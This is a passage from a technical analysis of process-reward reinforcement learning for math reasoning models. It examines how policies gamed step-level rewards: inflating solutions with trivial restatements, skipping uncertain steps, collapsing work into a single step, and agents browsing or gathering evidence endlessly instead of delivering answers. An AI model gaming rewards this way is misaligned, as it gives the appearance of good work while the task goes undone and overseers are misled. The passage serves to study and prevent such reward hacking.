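Here n is the number of reasoning steps in the solution, k is the number the judge labels correct, and y is again the verdict. If the verdict is Yes and every step is labeled correct, the reward is 1. If the verdict is No and four of five steps are labeled correct, the reward is 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.32. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a similar earlier reward that combines the average step score with a label for the correctness of the answer.

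With PRM-CoT as the judge, the step-augmented reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four rewards compared. On MATH-500 and the two AIME sets, the policies trained on the other three averaged 41.1% (verdict alone), 41.2% (Global Step-Reward) and 44.0% (Selective Advantage). Under the step-augmented reward, the training reward and the average number of steps per solution rose together throughout training. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned step inflation, but they report no collapse like the one that followed solution appending. The format checks were on during this run and did not prevent step inflation.

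### From 19 steps to 39

Rahman and colleagues print two solutions to the same problem, one from update 80 and one from update 270. The problem asks for the sum of all integer bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. With b above 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the sum is 70.

Both solutions reach 70. The earlier one takes 19 steps and the later one 39. Most of the extra steps restate something or divide up simple arithmetic:

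| Task | Update 80 | Update 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Convert 17 from base b | Step 2 writes it as 1·b + 7 = b + 7 | Step 2 notes that it is a number in base b, step 5 considers it again, step 6 writes 1·b + 7, and step 7 simplifies this to b + 7 |
| Convert 97 from base b | Step 3 writes it as 9b + 7 | Steps 3, 8, 9 and 10 go through the same four stages |
| Find the bases | Steps 15 to 17 get 21 and 49 from the divisors 28 and 56 | Steps 30 to 36 try 14, 28 and 56, with a separate step each time to check that b is above 9 |

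The later solution opens with a step about the need to understand the problem and its notation. A judge has little reason to label such a step incorrect.

The example illustrates step inflation, but it does not show that the extra steps raised the reward. All 19 steps of the earlier solution are sound, so an accurate judge would have given it the maximum reward of 1. In the later solution, step 29 mistakenly lists 14 as a relevant divisor, although step 27 requires a number above 16. Step 31 then rules 14 out. A strict judge would label one of the 39 steps incorrect, and with a Yes verdict the reward would be 0.99. The longer solution therefore probably earned no more than the shorter one on this problem, and the policy must have learned to add steps on other problems.

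### When an extra step raises the reward

The formula shows where the extra steps could have paid off. If the judge labels w of n steps incorrect, the share of correct steps is 1 − w/n. When w is 0, the share is 1 at any length and padding gains nothing. When w is above 0, every additional correct step makes w/n smaller. For a solution with a No verdict, the formula gives these rewards:

| Steps in the solution | One step labelled incorrect | Three steps labelled incorrect |
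|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The last column matters because one mistake can cause several steps to be labelled incorrect. Qwen3-32B's labelling prompt includes an example solution with a calculation error in step 4. The example also labels steps 5 and 6 incorrect, even though step 6 only rounds a number and rounds it properly. If PRM-CoT learned to do the same, an error in the third of five steps would lead it to label three steps incorrect. Padding would then raise the reward more, but only if it came before the error, because the judge would also reject the steps after the error. The 39-step solution is most stretched at the beginning, but this is weak evidence because the beginning of a solution is also the easiest part to restate.

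More generally, an extra step raises the expected share of correct steps if the probability that the judge accepts it is higher than the share accepted so far. The reward therefore favours steps that are almost impossible to get wrong, whether or not they help to solve the problem. Adding an easy exercise raised self-certainty in the same way, because self-certainty is also an average.

Padding a correct solution with trivial steps can also raise its reward if the judge has wrongly rejected one of its steps. With a Yes verdict and one rejected step, the reward is 0.92 for a 5-step solution and 0.98 for a 20-step solution. This works only if the judge rejects difficult steps more often than trivial ones. If it rejected every kind of step equally often, the expected share of steps judged correct would be the same at any length.

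These gains are small in absolute terms, and they shrink as the solution gets longer. For a solution with one error, going from 5 steps to 10 adds 0.04 to the reward, and going from 20 to 40 adds only 0.01. Padding can't raise the reward of a failed solution above 0.4, while a Yes verdict alone adds 0.6. If GRPO used the raw rewards, a policy would gain much more by solving the problem than by padding.

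### How group normalisation magnifies the gain

GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this difference in scale. Suppose all four solutions in a group fail, each with one incorrect step. Three of them have 5 steps and a reward of 0.32, and the fourth has 20 steps and a reward of 0.38. The mean is 0.335 and the standard deviation is about 0.026, so the padded solution has an advantage of 0.045 / 0.026, or about 1.73. The other three each have an advantage of about −0.58.

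Under a ground-truth reward, a group with one right answer and three wrong ones has the same advantages. GRPO therefore reinforces 15 needless steps as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct solution in a group.

Reducing the weight of the step share would not shrink the padded solution's advantage in such a group. With a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.4, the rewards would be 0.032 and 0.038, and the padded solution's advantage would still be 1.73. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) proves a general version of this result. When every attempt in a group fails and a small side reward accounts for most of the remaining variation, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the side reward's weight.

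Wang tested this on language-model agents that carry out household tasks in a text environment. The agent earned 10 points for a successful attempt and a side reward for predicting what it would observe next. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the side reward, and in all three runs the agent ended up completing at most 1% of its tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate matched that of an agent trained without the side reward. These agents did not write mathematics and no judge scored them, but the experiment isolates the effect of the division, which Rahman and colleagues did not try to do.

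The effect is weaker when one solution in the group succeeds. With rewards of 0.32, 0.32, 0.38 and 1.00, the advantages are −0.64, −0.64, −0.44 and 1.73. Training still discourages the padded failure, though slightly less than the other two failures. The pressure to pad should therefore come mainly from groups in which every solution gets the same verdict, such as those for problems the policy cannot solve.

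Under a verdict-only reward, those groups have almost no effect on training. Some researchers want step scores because they change this. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) points out that a shared outcome reward cancels within the group, so the step scores can distinguish between attempts with identical outcomes. This helps if the higher-scoring attempt is really better. In the group of four above, every solution contains one error, and the higher score reflects only the number of steps.

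The judge's mistakes also have more influence in these groups. If it wrongly rejects one additional step in a five-step failure, the reward drops from 0.32 to 0.24. In a group with three other failures at 0.32, that solution gets an advantage of −1.73. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives the general result that, under GRPO's normalisation, problems whose rewards vary little produce disproportionately noisy updates. Padding and noise could both have contributed to the low accuracy of the step-augmented reward, but the published results do not separate their effects.

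This explains how the policy could have learned step inflation, but Rahman and colleagues did not trace how it actually did. If the derivation is right, solutions should lengthen first on problems where the whole group fails. One could test this by comparing step counts on solved and unsolved problems early in training. The share of correct steps is also not the only possible cause of longer solutions, since step counts also grew in a run with Selective Advantage, whose reward does not include that share.

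*Break the Block* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different kind of model, the diffusion language model, which fills in text block by block. It trained these models to mark the boundaries of their own reasoning blocks. When nothing limited the number of markers, the model raised its reward by inserting more and more of them, splitting single computations into fragments. With a suitable limit, the blocks matched meaningful steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already found unnecessary reasoning steps in training with a process reward model.

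### A policy that left out the difficult steps

Rewarding the share of correct steps can also have the opposite effect. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They found such reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct answers from three language models, and trained a four-billion-parameter judge to detect it by finding the first error in a solution.

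In one experiment, Ding and colleagues used a step-ratio reward, based on the proportion of correct steps before the first detected error. The policy at first improved faster than one trained on a ground-truth reward, but then its progress stalled. They report that the policy tended to write only the steps in which it was very confident and to skip the uncertain ones, which left gaps in the reasoning.

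A policy can raise an average by adding items that score above it or by removing items that score below it. If a solution has ten steps and the first error is in the sixth, only the first five count as correct, and the ratio is 5/10, or 0.5. Adding ten safe steps before the error raises the ratio to 15/20, or 0.75. Leaving out the sixth step instead raises it to 9/9, or 1, if the judge accepts all the other steps.

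Removing a faulty step is more effective than padding the solution with extra steps. Under the step-augmented reward, a failed solution with one error in five steps gets 0.32. Dropping the faulty step would raise this to 0.40 if the judge accepted the other four, while padding only approaches 0.40. Removal also requires less text. Why the policy trained by Rahman and colleagues added steps at all therefore needs an explanation.

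### What may decide between adding and leaving out

The most likely reason is that the two judges treated gaps differently. The labelling instructions for PRM-CoT's training data counted omissions as errors, so a judge trained on these labels might reject the step after a gap. The FAPO judge is prompted to find the first paragraph that contains an error, and its prompt does not mention missing steps. The prompt also includes the correct answer, so a solution that jumps to it may look sound to the judge.

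PRM-CoT judged solutions without an answer key, so a gap in a solution left it with less to confirm. A No verdict lowered the reward by 0.6, more than the entire step share could add. It was therefore risky for the policy to leave out a difficult step but safe to restate the notation.

The policies' starting points may also have mattered. Both studies trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Ding and colleagues also trained a larger Qwen model. Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on solutions with tagged steps, which probably made gaps rare. Ding and colleagues started from pretrained models whose outputs already often contained guessed answers and jumps in reasoning, so GRPO had more gaps to reinforce.

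Two other differences between the studies should have made padding more attractive in FAPO, yet its policy skipped steps. FAPO's limit on solution length was 8,192 tokens or more, compared with 2,048 in the run with step inflation, so its policies had more room for padding. FAPO also gave every token in an update the same weight, whereas Rahman and colleagues averaged within each solution first. Equal weights increase the total influence of a long solution with a positive advantage.

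No experiment has tested these explanations directly. One could train the same policy twice on the same ratio and change only whether the judge counts a gap as an error. Researchers could also check for both habits in a single run, because a policy could stretch the easy parts of a solution and skip the hard ones. The total number of steps might then barely change, so monitoring only step counts would miss it.

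### Changing how step labels enter the reward

Ding and colleagues kept their judge but stopped using a ratio. In the final version of FAPO, a wrong answer gets −1, a right answer gets 1, and a right answer with a detected error gets 0. The deduction for an error is the same in a solution of 5 steps as in one of 40, so padding cannot dilute it. On AIME 2024, their policy with 32 billion parameters reached 42.4%, compared with 38.9% for one trained on the ground-truth reward alone, and 7.1% of its correct answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 15.5%. A policy could still avoid the deduction by leaving out the step that contains the error. Unlike the step-augmented reward, this method also requires known answers.

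*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter rule that gives the outcome reward only if the whole reasoning process is correct. This also removes the share of correct steps from the reward, but it gives up partial credit, which was the reason for counting steps.

Another option is to give credit for the reasoning only when the result is right, as *ReCode* (2025) does for programming, where the code has to work. Under this rule, the step-augmented reward would be 0 for every solution with a No verdict, so groups of failures would no longer reinforce padding. Rewards would still differ within groups in which every solution succeeds. *ReCode* counts this as a benefit because the policy can keep learning which correct solutions are better reasoned. But when the reward includes the share of correct steps, padding could still raise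 the reward of a correct solution that has one rejected step.

Developers can also phase out the step reward during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos, with a judge scoring each turn. With a fixed weight on these scores, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often never delivered a result. It ran out of room in 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% under an outcome reward alone. Gradually reducing the weight to zero during training largely solved the problem. The average score on three of the four task types was then 0.568, about the same as 0.559 under the outcome reward alone, and the agent improved more on the fourth.

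The schedule has to reduce the weight to zero early enough. One of Wang's runs also reduced the weight gradually, but the agent began to fail when about two thirds of the original weight remained, as expected if the normalisation cancels any weight above zero.

Removing the division by the standard deviation stops the magnification. In the group of four failures, the padded solution would then have an advantage of 0.045, while a flawless solution among three failures at 0.32 would have 0.51, about eleven times as much. Padding would still raise the reward slightly, but it would no longer count as much as a correct solution. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when rewards were fine-grained and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and accurate.

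Finally, developers can limit the number of steps directly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) averages step scores much as the step-augmented reward does, but adds a penalty based on the number of steps and uses the result only to decide which solutions to keep for training. The reward itself depends only on the outcome. Such a limit must also exclude solutions with too few steps, so the method discards correct solutions that are not divided into steps.

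## Step growth when only some steps receive credit

Step labels can also affect training without being part of the reward. In Selective Advantage, the reward is the verdict alone, so a solution's advantage Aᵢ depends only on its own verdict and those of the other solutions in its group. The step labels then decide which tokens receive this advantage:

| | Tokens in a step the judge labels correct | Tokens in a step the judge labels incorrect |
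|---|---|---|
| Solution with a positive advantage | Aᵢ | 0 |
| Solution with a negative advantage | 0 | Aᵢ |

Training on the verdict alone gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so it discourages the sound opening of a failed solution along with the later mistake, and reinforces a faulty step in a successful one. Rahman and colleagues' Selective Advantage is meant to fix this. Suppose half the group succeeds, so that successful solutions get an advantage of +1 and failed ones get −1, and the judge rejects the last three steps of a failed ten-step solution. Training on the verdict alone gives all ten steps −1, while Selective Advantage gives −1 to the last three and 0 to the first seven.

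When the researchers used this method without a step penalty (a deduction meant to limit the number of steps), the training reward and the average number of steps both rose throughout training. They describe the growth as even more dramatic than under the step-augmented reward.

The evidence that this was reward hacking is incomplete. The paper does not specify whether Selective Advantage reached 44.0% accuracy with or without the step penalty, so accuracy may have kept improving while the solutions grew. It also does not plot step counts for the verdict-only reward, and that comparison would have shown how much of the growth came from selecting steps.

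### Errors that the judge misses

Rahman and colleagues give two explanations for the growth in steps. In their main text, they attribute it to the share of correct steps, as they do for the step-augmented reward. This can't be right for Selective Advantage, because its reward doesn't include that share.

The paper's appendix gives a more plausible explanation. As solutions get longer, PRM-CoT assesses them less accurately and flags only a few steps as incorrect, so nearly all steps keep their advantage and the selection has no effect.

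PRM-CoT may well have been unreliable on long solutions. To check the consensus labels used to train the judges, the researchers labelled 75 solutions by hand. These had 788 steps in total, an average of about 10.5 each. If they were typical of the training data, PRM-CoT was trained on few solutions with 40 steps. However, the researchers do not report how its accuracy changes with the number of steps.

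The formula supports the rest of their account only for successful solutions. If the judge labels nearly every step of a successful solution correct, nearly every step keeps its positive advantage, and the result is almost the same as training on the verdict alone. In a failed solution, a step keeps its negative advantage only if the judge flags it. An error that the judge misses gets no penalty, and a failed solution with no flagged steps drops out of the update. The selection therefore still has an effect on failed solutions when the judge misses errors, because it removes penalties that training on the verdict alone would apply.

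The following numbers are derived from the formula, not measured. If the judge flags two steps in a failed solution of 10 steps, the penalty covers 20% of the solution. If it flags two in a solution of 40 steps, the penalty covers 5%. Suppose all steps are equally long, eight of 16 solutions succeed, and the judge accepts every step in those eight. Averaging over each solution's tokens, as in the objective that Rahman and colleagues print, gives these totals for the group:

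| Training signal | Total positive advantage | Total negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 8 | −8 |
| Selective Advantage, 2 of 10 steps flagged in each failure | 8 | −1.6 |
| Selective Advantage, 2 of 40 steps flagged in each failure | 8 | −0.4 |

This can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes. If the two flagged steps are the only errors in the 40-step solution, the judge has labeled every step correctly, yet the 30 additional harmless steps still reduce the penalty by three quarters.

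### Why harmless steps could spread

The incentive to add steps must come from successful solutions, because the harmless steps in a failed solution get an advantage of zero. A smaller penalty alone therefore does not explain why the policy adds steps.

This also follows from the formula. Whether training favors a step depends on how its average advantage compares with that of other steps the policy could have written at the same point. Suppose again that half the group succeeds. A step that restates the problem, and that the judge always accepts, gets +1 in successful solutions and 0 in failed ones, or 0.5 on average. A difficult step that the judge rejects one time in five, equally often in both kinds of solution, averages 0.8 in successful solutions and −0.2 in failed ones, or 0.3 overall. Training on the verdict alone would give both steps an average of 0.

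The policy must eventually write the difficult step to solve the problem, but it can restate something first. Each token's advantage depends only on the verdict and the label of its own step, so postponing the difficult step carries no penalty until the solution approaches the limit of 2,048 tokens. This incentive to postpone exists even with an accurate judge, since a correct restatement deserves the label "correct".

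Under the step-augmented reward, the pressure to pad solutions with extra steps should be strongest on problems where every attempt fails. Under Selective Advantage, all advantages on those problems are zero, so they create no such pressure. Solutions should lengthen first on problems where the judge accepts some attempts and rejects others. Researchers could check this by tracking step counts separately for each kind of problem.

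The judge's difficulty judging long solutions may have contributed in another way. Its verdict follows its step labels, so if it misses errors in long solutions, it may also give them more Yes verdicts. Adding steps would then raise the reward directly. The rising training reward is consistent with this, but also with real improvement in solving problems. Adding steps would also raise the reward in training on the verdict alone, so this effect would not explain why growth should be worse under Selective Advantage.

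### Averaging over tokens

The calculation above divides each solution's contribution by its length, which biases GRPO towards short correct answers and long wrong ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division in all five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization that it examined, including verl's, although that algorithm's objective does not contain it.

The bias probably doesn't explain the growth in steps, because it lengthens text mainly through the penalties on failed solutions, and Selective Advantage removes most of those penalties. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that GRPO should favour shorter responses when it trains only on successful ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses.

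*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* reports a similar effect in GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of individual tokens. According to the paper, this clipping removes more of the failed responses, so successful ones dominate the update. When the other settings were identical, responses became longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

On this evidence, the length bias should have made solutions shorter under Selective Advantage, so it is unlikely to have caused the growth in steps. However, the steps may have become shorter, since a policy can split the same text into more steps. Rahman and colleagues plot the number of steps for this run but not the number of tokens.

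The kind of averaging they used is also uncertain. Their printed objective divides by the length of each response, but they ran it in verl, which by default averages over all tokens in the group, according to *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). With that setting, padding one solution dilutes its penalty much less. If 16 solutions have 200 tokens each and one grows to 800, the weight of its flagged tokens falls by about 16%, compared with 75% when each response is averaged separately. If all 16 grow to 800 tokens, the weight falls by 75% under either method.

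Averaging over all tokens is also biased. Huang and colleagues show that it weights successes and failures by their average lengths, so the penalties dominate if wrong answers are longer. They compared it with averaging within each response on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same group size and token limit as the ScalePRM study but a ground-truth reward. On one of their two training sets, averaging over all tokens gave a slightly higher peak accuracy across six benchmarks (35.95% against 35.78%) but a lower final accuracy (33.64% against 34.46%). Averaging within each response worked better for a smaller Qwen model. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much response lengths vary and how much longer the wrong answers are.

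The direction of the length bias also depends on the task. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a model lists the objects in an image, and a good response with about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens. A response that stops early may be a tenth as long, so averaging within each response gives each of its tokens about ten times the weight. The paper argues that this pushes the model towards listing fewer objects.

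*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, makes gradients noisier. When *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* repeated its experiments with Dr. GRPO, the performance trends stayed the same. The choice of averaging can clearly change response length, but these results give little reason to expect a large effect on accuracy in mathematics.

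### Credit up to the first mistake

Selective Advantage depends on the judge finding every error in a failed solution, whereas Cliff, a method released in September 2026, needs it to find only the first. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLIFF* that checking a solution beyond its first error adds little, because the rest builds on that mistake.

Their judge is an existing language model without special training. It first solves the problem itself, and if a program confirms its answer, it compares the policy's solutions with its own and marks the first mistake in each wrong one. If its answer is wrong, the group gets ordinary GRPO advantages. The tokens otherwise get these advantages:

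- In a correct solution: A₊ − b
- In a wrong solution, before the first mistake: λA₊ − b
- In a wrong solution, from the first mistake onwards: A₋ − b

A₊ and A₋ are the usual GRPO advantages for right and wrong answers. The weight λ sets how much credit the sound opening gets, and the offset b makes the advantages average to zero across all tokens in the group.

For example, suppose half the solutions are correct, all have the same length, and every wrong solution makes its first mistake halfway through. The formula then gives:

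| λ | b | Correct solution | Before the first mistake | From the first mistake onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.125 | −1.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

With λ = 1, the opening of a wrong solution earns as much per token as a correct solution, so the policy could gain by lengthening the opening and delaying the first risky step. With λ = 0, the opening still gets a slightly negative advantage in this example, but it is much less negative than the advantage for the rest of the solution.

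Han and colleagues give two conditions that together rule out this kind of length hacking. One is that a correct solution must always have a higher total advantage than a wrong one, even one that reaches the token limit. When b is positive, this holds if λ is below the average length of correct solutions divided by the limit. In their runs this ratio was about 0.3.

Second, a wrong solution must not be able to raise its total advantage by lengthening its opening. Each extra token there adds λA₊ − b, so λ must be at most b/A₊. They observed values of b around 0.05, so λ could be at most about 0.05 when half the group succeeds and A₊ is 1, and they set it to 0.

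Han and colleagues conclude that λ = 0 rules out gains from lengthening alone, but their analysis covers only groups with a positive offset b. The offset can be negative when correct solutions are much shorter than wrong ones. Suppose half the group succeeds, correct solutions have 100 tokens, and wrong ones have 400, with the first mistake after 40. Then b is −0.52, and each token before the mistake gets +0.52 even with λ = 0. They leave such groups aside because the overall pressure in them is towards shorter responses, but the second condition does not hold in these groups.

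They also trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with three values of λ and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.68% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.66% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.67% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 63.98% | 1,959 |

The jump in length at λ = 1 fits the theory. At λ = 0.5, which is above both derived limits, solutions were not longer than at λ = 0, so the conditions seem stricter than necessary in practice. The runs were also short, with 200 updates, a batch size of 64 and 12 solutions per problem, or about 154,000 solutions if the batch size counts problems. The ScalePRM policy generated that many in 38 updates, so slow growth like that seen under Selective Advantage might not have had time to appear.

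### Telling padding from progress

Han and colleagues do not consider the second condition essential. A longer opening is a problem only if the added text is padding or repetition. If the added text is real reasoning that carries the solution further before it fails, the method is meant to reward it. The advantage formula does not distinguish the two cases, so in their view only the judge's assessment can.

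The judge's prompt lists repetitive or incoherent text as a mistake, but it forbids the judge to flag a step for being "merely unnecessary, verbose, or informal". When unsure, the judge must treat a step as correct. These rules keep the judge from penalizing unusual but valid solutions, but they would also keep it from penalizing most of the needless restatements in the 39-step ScalePRM example. With λ = 0, the judge's leniency matters less because the opening steps usually earn no credit.

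They ask the judge to mark the point where a solution gets stuck or starts repeating itself. They also treat any solution that reaches the token limit as wrong from the first token. Without this rule, a policy could keep writing harmless text until it reached the limit, and the judge might find no mistake in it.

In an experiment in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge located the first faulty turn in each failed attempt by a language-model agent, and the turns before it received positive credit, with more for the earlier ones. This improved results by 3.2 points on household tasks in a text environment, where each action leads to the next. In an online shopping task, it lowered the score by 42 points, because the agent could earn credit for browsing without buying. An agent that had to search for information stopped answering in 96% of its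 attempts, and its success rate fell to zero.

A judge that looks only for errors would have been right to accept the searching, because it was not a mistake. To prevent this failure, the judge would also have to assess whether each turn brought the agent closer to an answer. *Save the Good Prefix* instead limits the incentive to add steps by giving a single fixed bonus at the end of a sound opening section, so the bonus does not grow with the number of steps.

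## Step reduction when step scores are divided by the number of steps

A policy that earns credit for every correct step can increase its reward by writing more steps. Zha, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *RL Tango* by dividing each step's score by the number of steps in the solution. When Rahman and colleagues used the same rule, their policy put each solution into a single step.

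### How TANGO scores steps

TANGO, the method in *RL Tango*, trains a policy and a judge in turns. The judge labels each of the K steps in a solution, and step k gets the score

rₖ = +1/K if the label is "correct", −1/K if it is "incorrect"

A ten-step solution with eight correct steps has a total score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and so does a twenty-step solution with sixteen correct steps. Zha and colleagues divided by the number of steps so that the scoring would not favor more or fewer steps, and the policy could adapt the number to the problem.

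To turn these scores into advantages, they used a rule from *DeepSeekMath*. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), which has a language model assess the steps, describes the same rule. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the pooled step scores of the whole group, a token at position t gets:

A_step(t) = Σ (rₖ − μ)/σ, summed over every step k that ends at or after t

The final advantage mixes this sum with the ordinary advantage of the whole solution:

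A(t) = (1 − α) · A_outcome + α · A_step(t)

In TANGO, the outcome part depends on whether the final answer matches a known one. Rahman and colleagues replaced this check with the judge's verdict, set α to 0.2 and called the method Global Step-Reward. "Global" refers to the pooling, which they criticise for comparing steps from different positions in different solutions.

### The collapse to one step

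Global Step-Reward led the policy to write single-step solutions when there was no step penalty, a term Rahman and colleagues do not define. They add that the judge usually gave a "correct" label to the first part it parsed. A one-step solution could therefore get the full score of 1.

It is unclear how much harm this did, because a policy can remove the tags between steps without changing the reasoning. Rahman and colleagues report 41.2% accuracy for Global Step-Reward but do not say whether that run used the step penalty. They also do not report whether the one-step solutions had fewer tokens.

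The formula suggests that accuracy should change little. Once every solution has one step, each has a single score of +1 or −1, and normalising these scores works just like normalising verdicts. If the judge accepts every step, the step part is zero and the policy trains on the verdict alone, at 80% of its usual weight. If the penalty was off, this would fit the nearly identical 41.1% accuracy achieved with the verdict-only reward. Scoring steps would still have failed to serve its purpose.

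### Does dilution explain the collapse?

Rahman and colleagues attribute the collapse to diluted rewards. A correct step gets 1/1 = 1 in a one-step solution but only 1/10 in a ten-step solution, so they argue that the policy learns to put everything into one step.

This overlooks that the step scores are added together. A token in the first step of a fully correct ten-step solution gets credit for all ten scores, which add up to 1, the same total as in a correct one-step solution.

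The key choice comes partway through the first step, when the policy can either close the step or keep writing inside it. Both options are part of the first step, so both earn 1 before normalisation. From the second step onwards, splitting even earns a higher raw score. The rest of a solution earns 1/2 if the policy writes it as one step, and 9/10 in total if the policy splits it into nine. Dilution therefore cannot explain the collapse for solutions that the judge considers fully correct.

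The explanation works better for solutions with errors. A ten-step solution with four rejected steps has a total of 0.2. The same solution packed into one step gets 1 if the judge accepts that step and −1 otherwise. A strict judge would reject the step because it contains errors, but a judge that usually accepts the first part it parses would make packing worthwhile. In general, packing raises the expected total if the judge is more likely to accept the single step than an average step of the split version.

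### How subtracting the mean penalises extra steps

Normalisation creates a preference for fewer steps even when the judge makes no mistakes. The calculations here are derived from the published formula; Rahman and colleagues did not measure these effects. If a solution has K steps and a total raw score of R, each token in its first step gets

(R − Kμ)/σ

The rule subtracts the group mean once for every step, so each additional step costs μ.

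Suppose a group consists of a one-step solution and a ten-step solution, both fully correct. The single step scores 1 and each of the ten steps scores 0.1, so the eleven scores add up to 2. Their mean μ is 2/11, or 0.182, and their standard deviation σ is 0.259. Tokens in the one-step solution get (1 − 0.182)/0.259, or +3.16. In the ten-step solution, tokens in the first step get (1 − 1.818)/0.259, or −3.16, and tokens in the last step get −0.32.

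The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| One-step solution | Ten-step solution | Mean score μ | First-step tokens, one-step solution | First-step tokens, ten-step solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | all steps correct | 0.18 | +3.16 | −3.16 |
| incorrect | all steps correct | 0 | −3.16 | +3.16 |
| incorrect | all steps incorrect | −0.18 | −3.16 | +3.16 |

The two solutions in the first row are equally good, while in the second row one is right and the other is wrong. The gap between their advantages is the same in both rows, so the number of steps affects the advantage as much as correctness does here.

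Much smaller differences in length can also have a large effect. Suppose the judge accepts every step of 16 solutions, of which fifteen have ten steps and one has nine. All the verdicts are Yes, so the outcome part of the advantage is zero. The step scores are nearly identical, so σ is only about 0.0026, and dividing by it gives the first-step tokens of the nine-step solution an advantage of 36.7 and those of the ten-step solutions −2.4. When the step part has a weight of 0.2, the shorter solution gets 7.3, more than twice the 3.1 that a lone success in a group of failures would get from its verdict. The update rewards only having one step fewer, though clipping may limit how far it moves the policy.

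The preference for fewer steps is much weaker in groups with mixed labels. If eight of the solutions, including the nine-step one, are fully correct and the judge rejects half the steps in each of the other eight, first-step tokens get 6.3 in the nine-step solution and 5.7 in the correct ten-step ones. Most of the incentive to reduce steps should therefore come from problems that the policy already solves without errors, whereas the step-augmented reward should encourage padding mainly on problems where every attempt fails.

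The habit of writing one-step solutions should also persist once it has spread. If a single two-step solution appears among fifteen one-step solutions and the judge accepts every step, the tokens in its first step get −5.5, which would make it hard for the policy to learn to separate its steps again.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence for this mechanism in *Stop Summation*. They found that subtracting an average once per step penalised solutions with more steps, and their policy, trained with a scalar reward model, eventually wrote a single very long step.

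The preference for fewer steps arises only when solutions can differ in their number of steps. *SocialRL* (2026) analyses the same rule for conversations with a fixed number of turns and finds a bias that shrinks as the group grows. Every conversation there receives the same total penalty. When the number of steps varies, a larger group makes the estimate of μ more precise, but longer solutions still receive a larger total penalty.

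### When the preference reverses

The formula also implies that a negative mean score turns the penalty for each step into a bonus. In the last row of the table, both solutions are completely wrong, yet the first-step tokens of the ten-step solution get a positive advantage because it has more steps. Neither Zha and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues report this reversal.

The group mean is the sum of all solutions' totals divided by the total number of steps. A solution's total is positive if the judge accepts more than half of its steps. The group mean is positive only if the share of accepted steps, averaged over solutions, is above one half. The policy should therefore tend toward fewer steps on problems where most of its work looks sound and more steps on problems where it usually goes wrong early.

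Failed solutions can also have positive totals. Zha and colleagues show a 17-step attempt to count the integers for which a logarithmic expression is a real number. It reaches the wrong answer, 1,000. The judge accepts the first ten steps and rejects the last seven, so the total is 10/17 − 7/17, or about 0.18. Even if every solution in a group failed like this, training would still favour fewer steps.

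This may be why the policy trained by Rahman and colleagues learned to use fewer steps rather than more. It could already solve most MATH-500 problems before reinforcement learning, so positive means were probably common. The judge's tendency to accept the first part it parsed would have raised the mean further as solutions became shorter. On the hardest training problems, step counts may have risen at first, until the policy began packing work into fewer steps as it had on easier ones. This is a guess, because Rahman and colleagues do not break down step counts by difficulty.

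### Why TANGO may have avoided the collapse

Zha and colleagues do not report a collapse to one step, but they also do not publish step counts during training. On five mathematics benchmarks, GRPO with TANGO averaged 46.1% accuracy, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the outcome reward alone. This gain makes a harmful collapse unlikely, but it does not rule out some step reduction, since a solution packed into fewer steps can still be correct.

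The two studies used the same step formula and the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but their recipes differed in several other ways:

| | TANGO with GRPO | Rahman and colleagues' Global Step-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | match with a known answer | judge's verdict |
| Judge | one update for every three policy updates | frozen |
| Weight of the step part, α | 0.1 at first, falling to 0.001 | 0.2 throughout |
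| Solutions per problem | 5 | 16 |
| Reported collapse to one step | none | yes, without a step penalty |

The falling weight is the most direct safeguard against step reduction. Zha and colleagues wanted the step scores to guide early exploration and then fade, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking later in training. If the exponential decay covered the whole run, the average weight was about 0.02, a tenth of the weight that Rahman and colleagues used. (With REINFORCE++, an algorithm that normalises rewards over the whole batch, they started at 0.5.)

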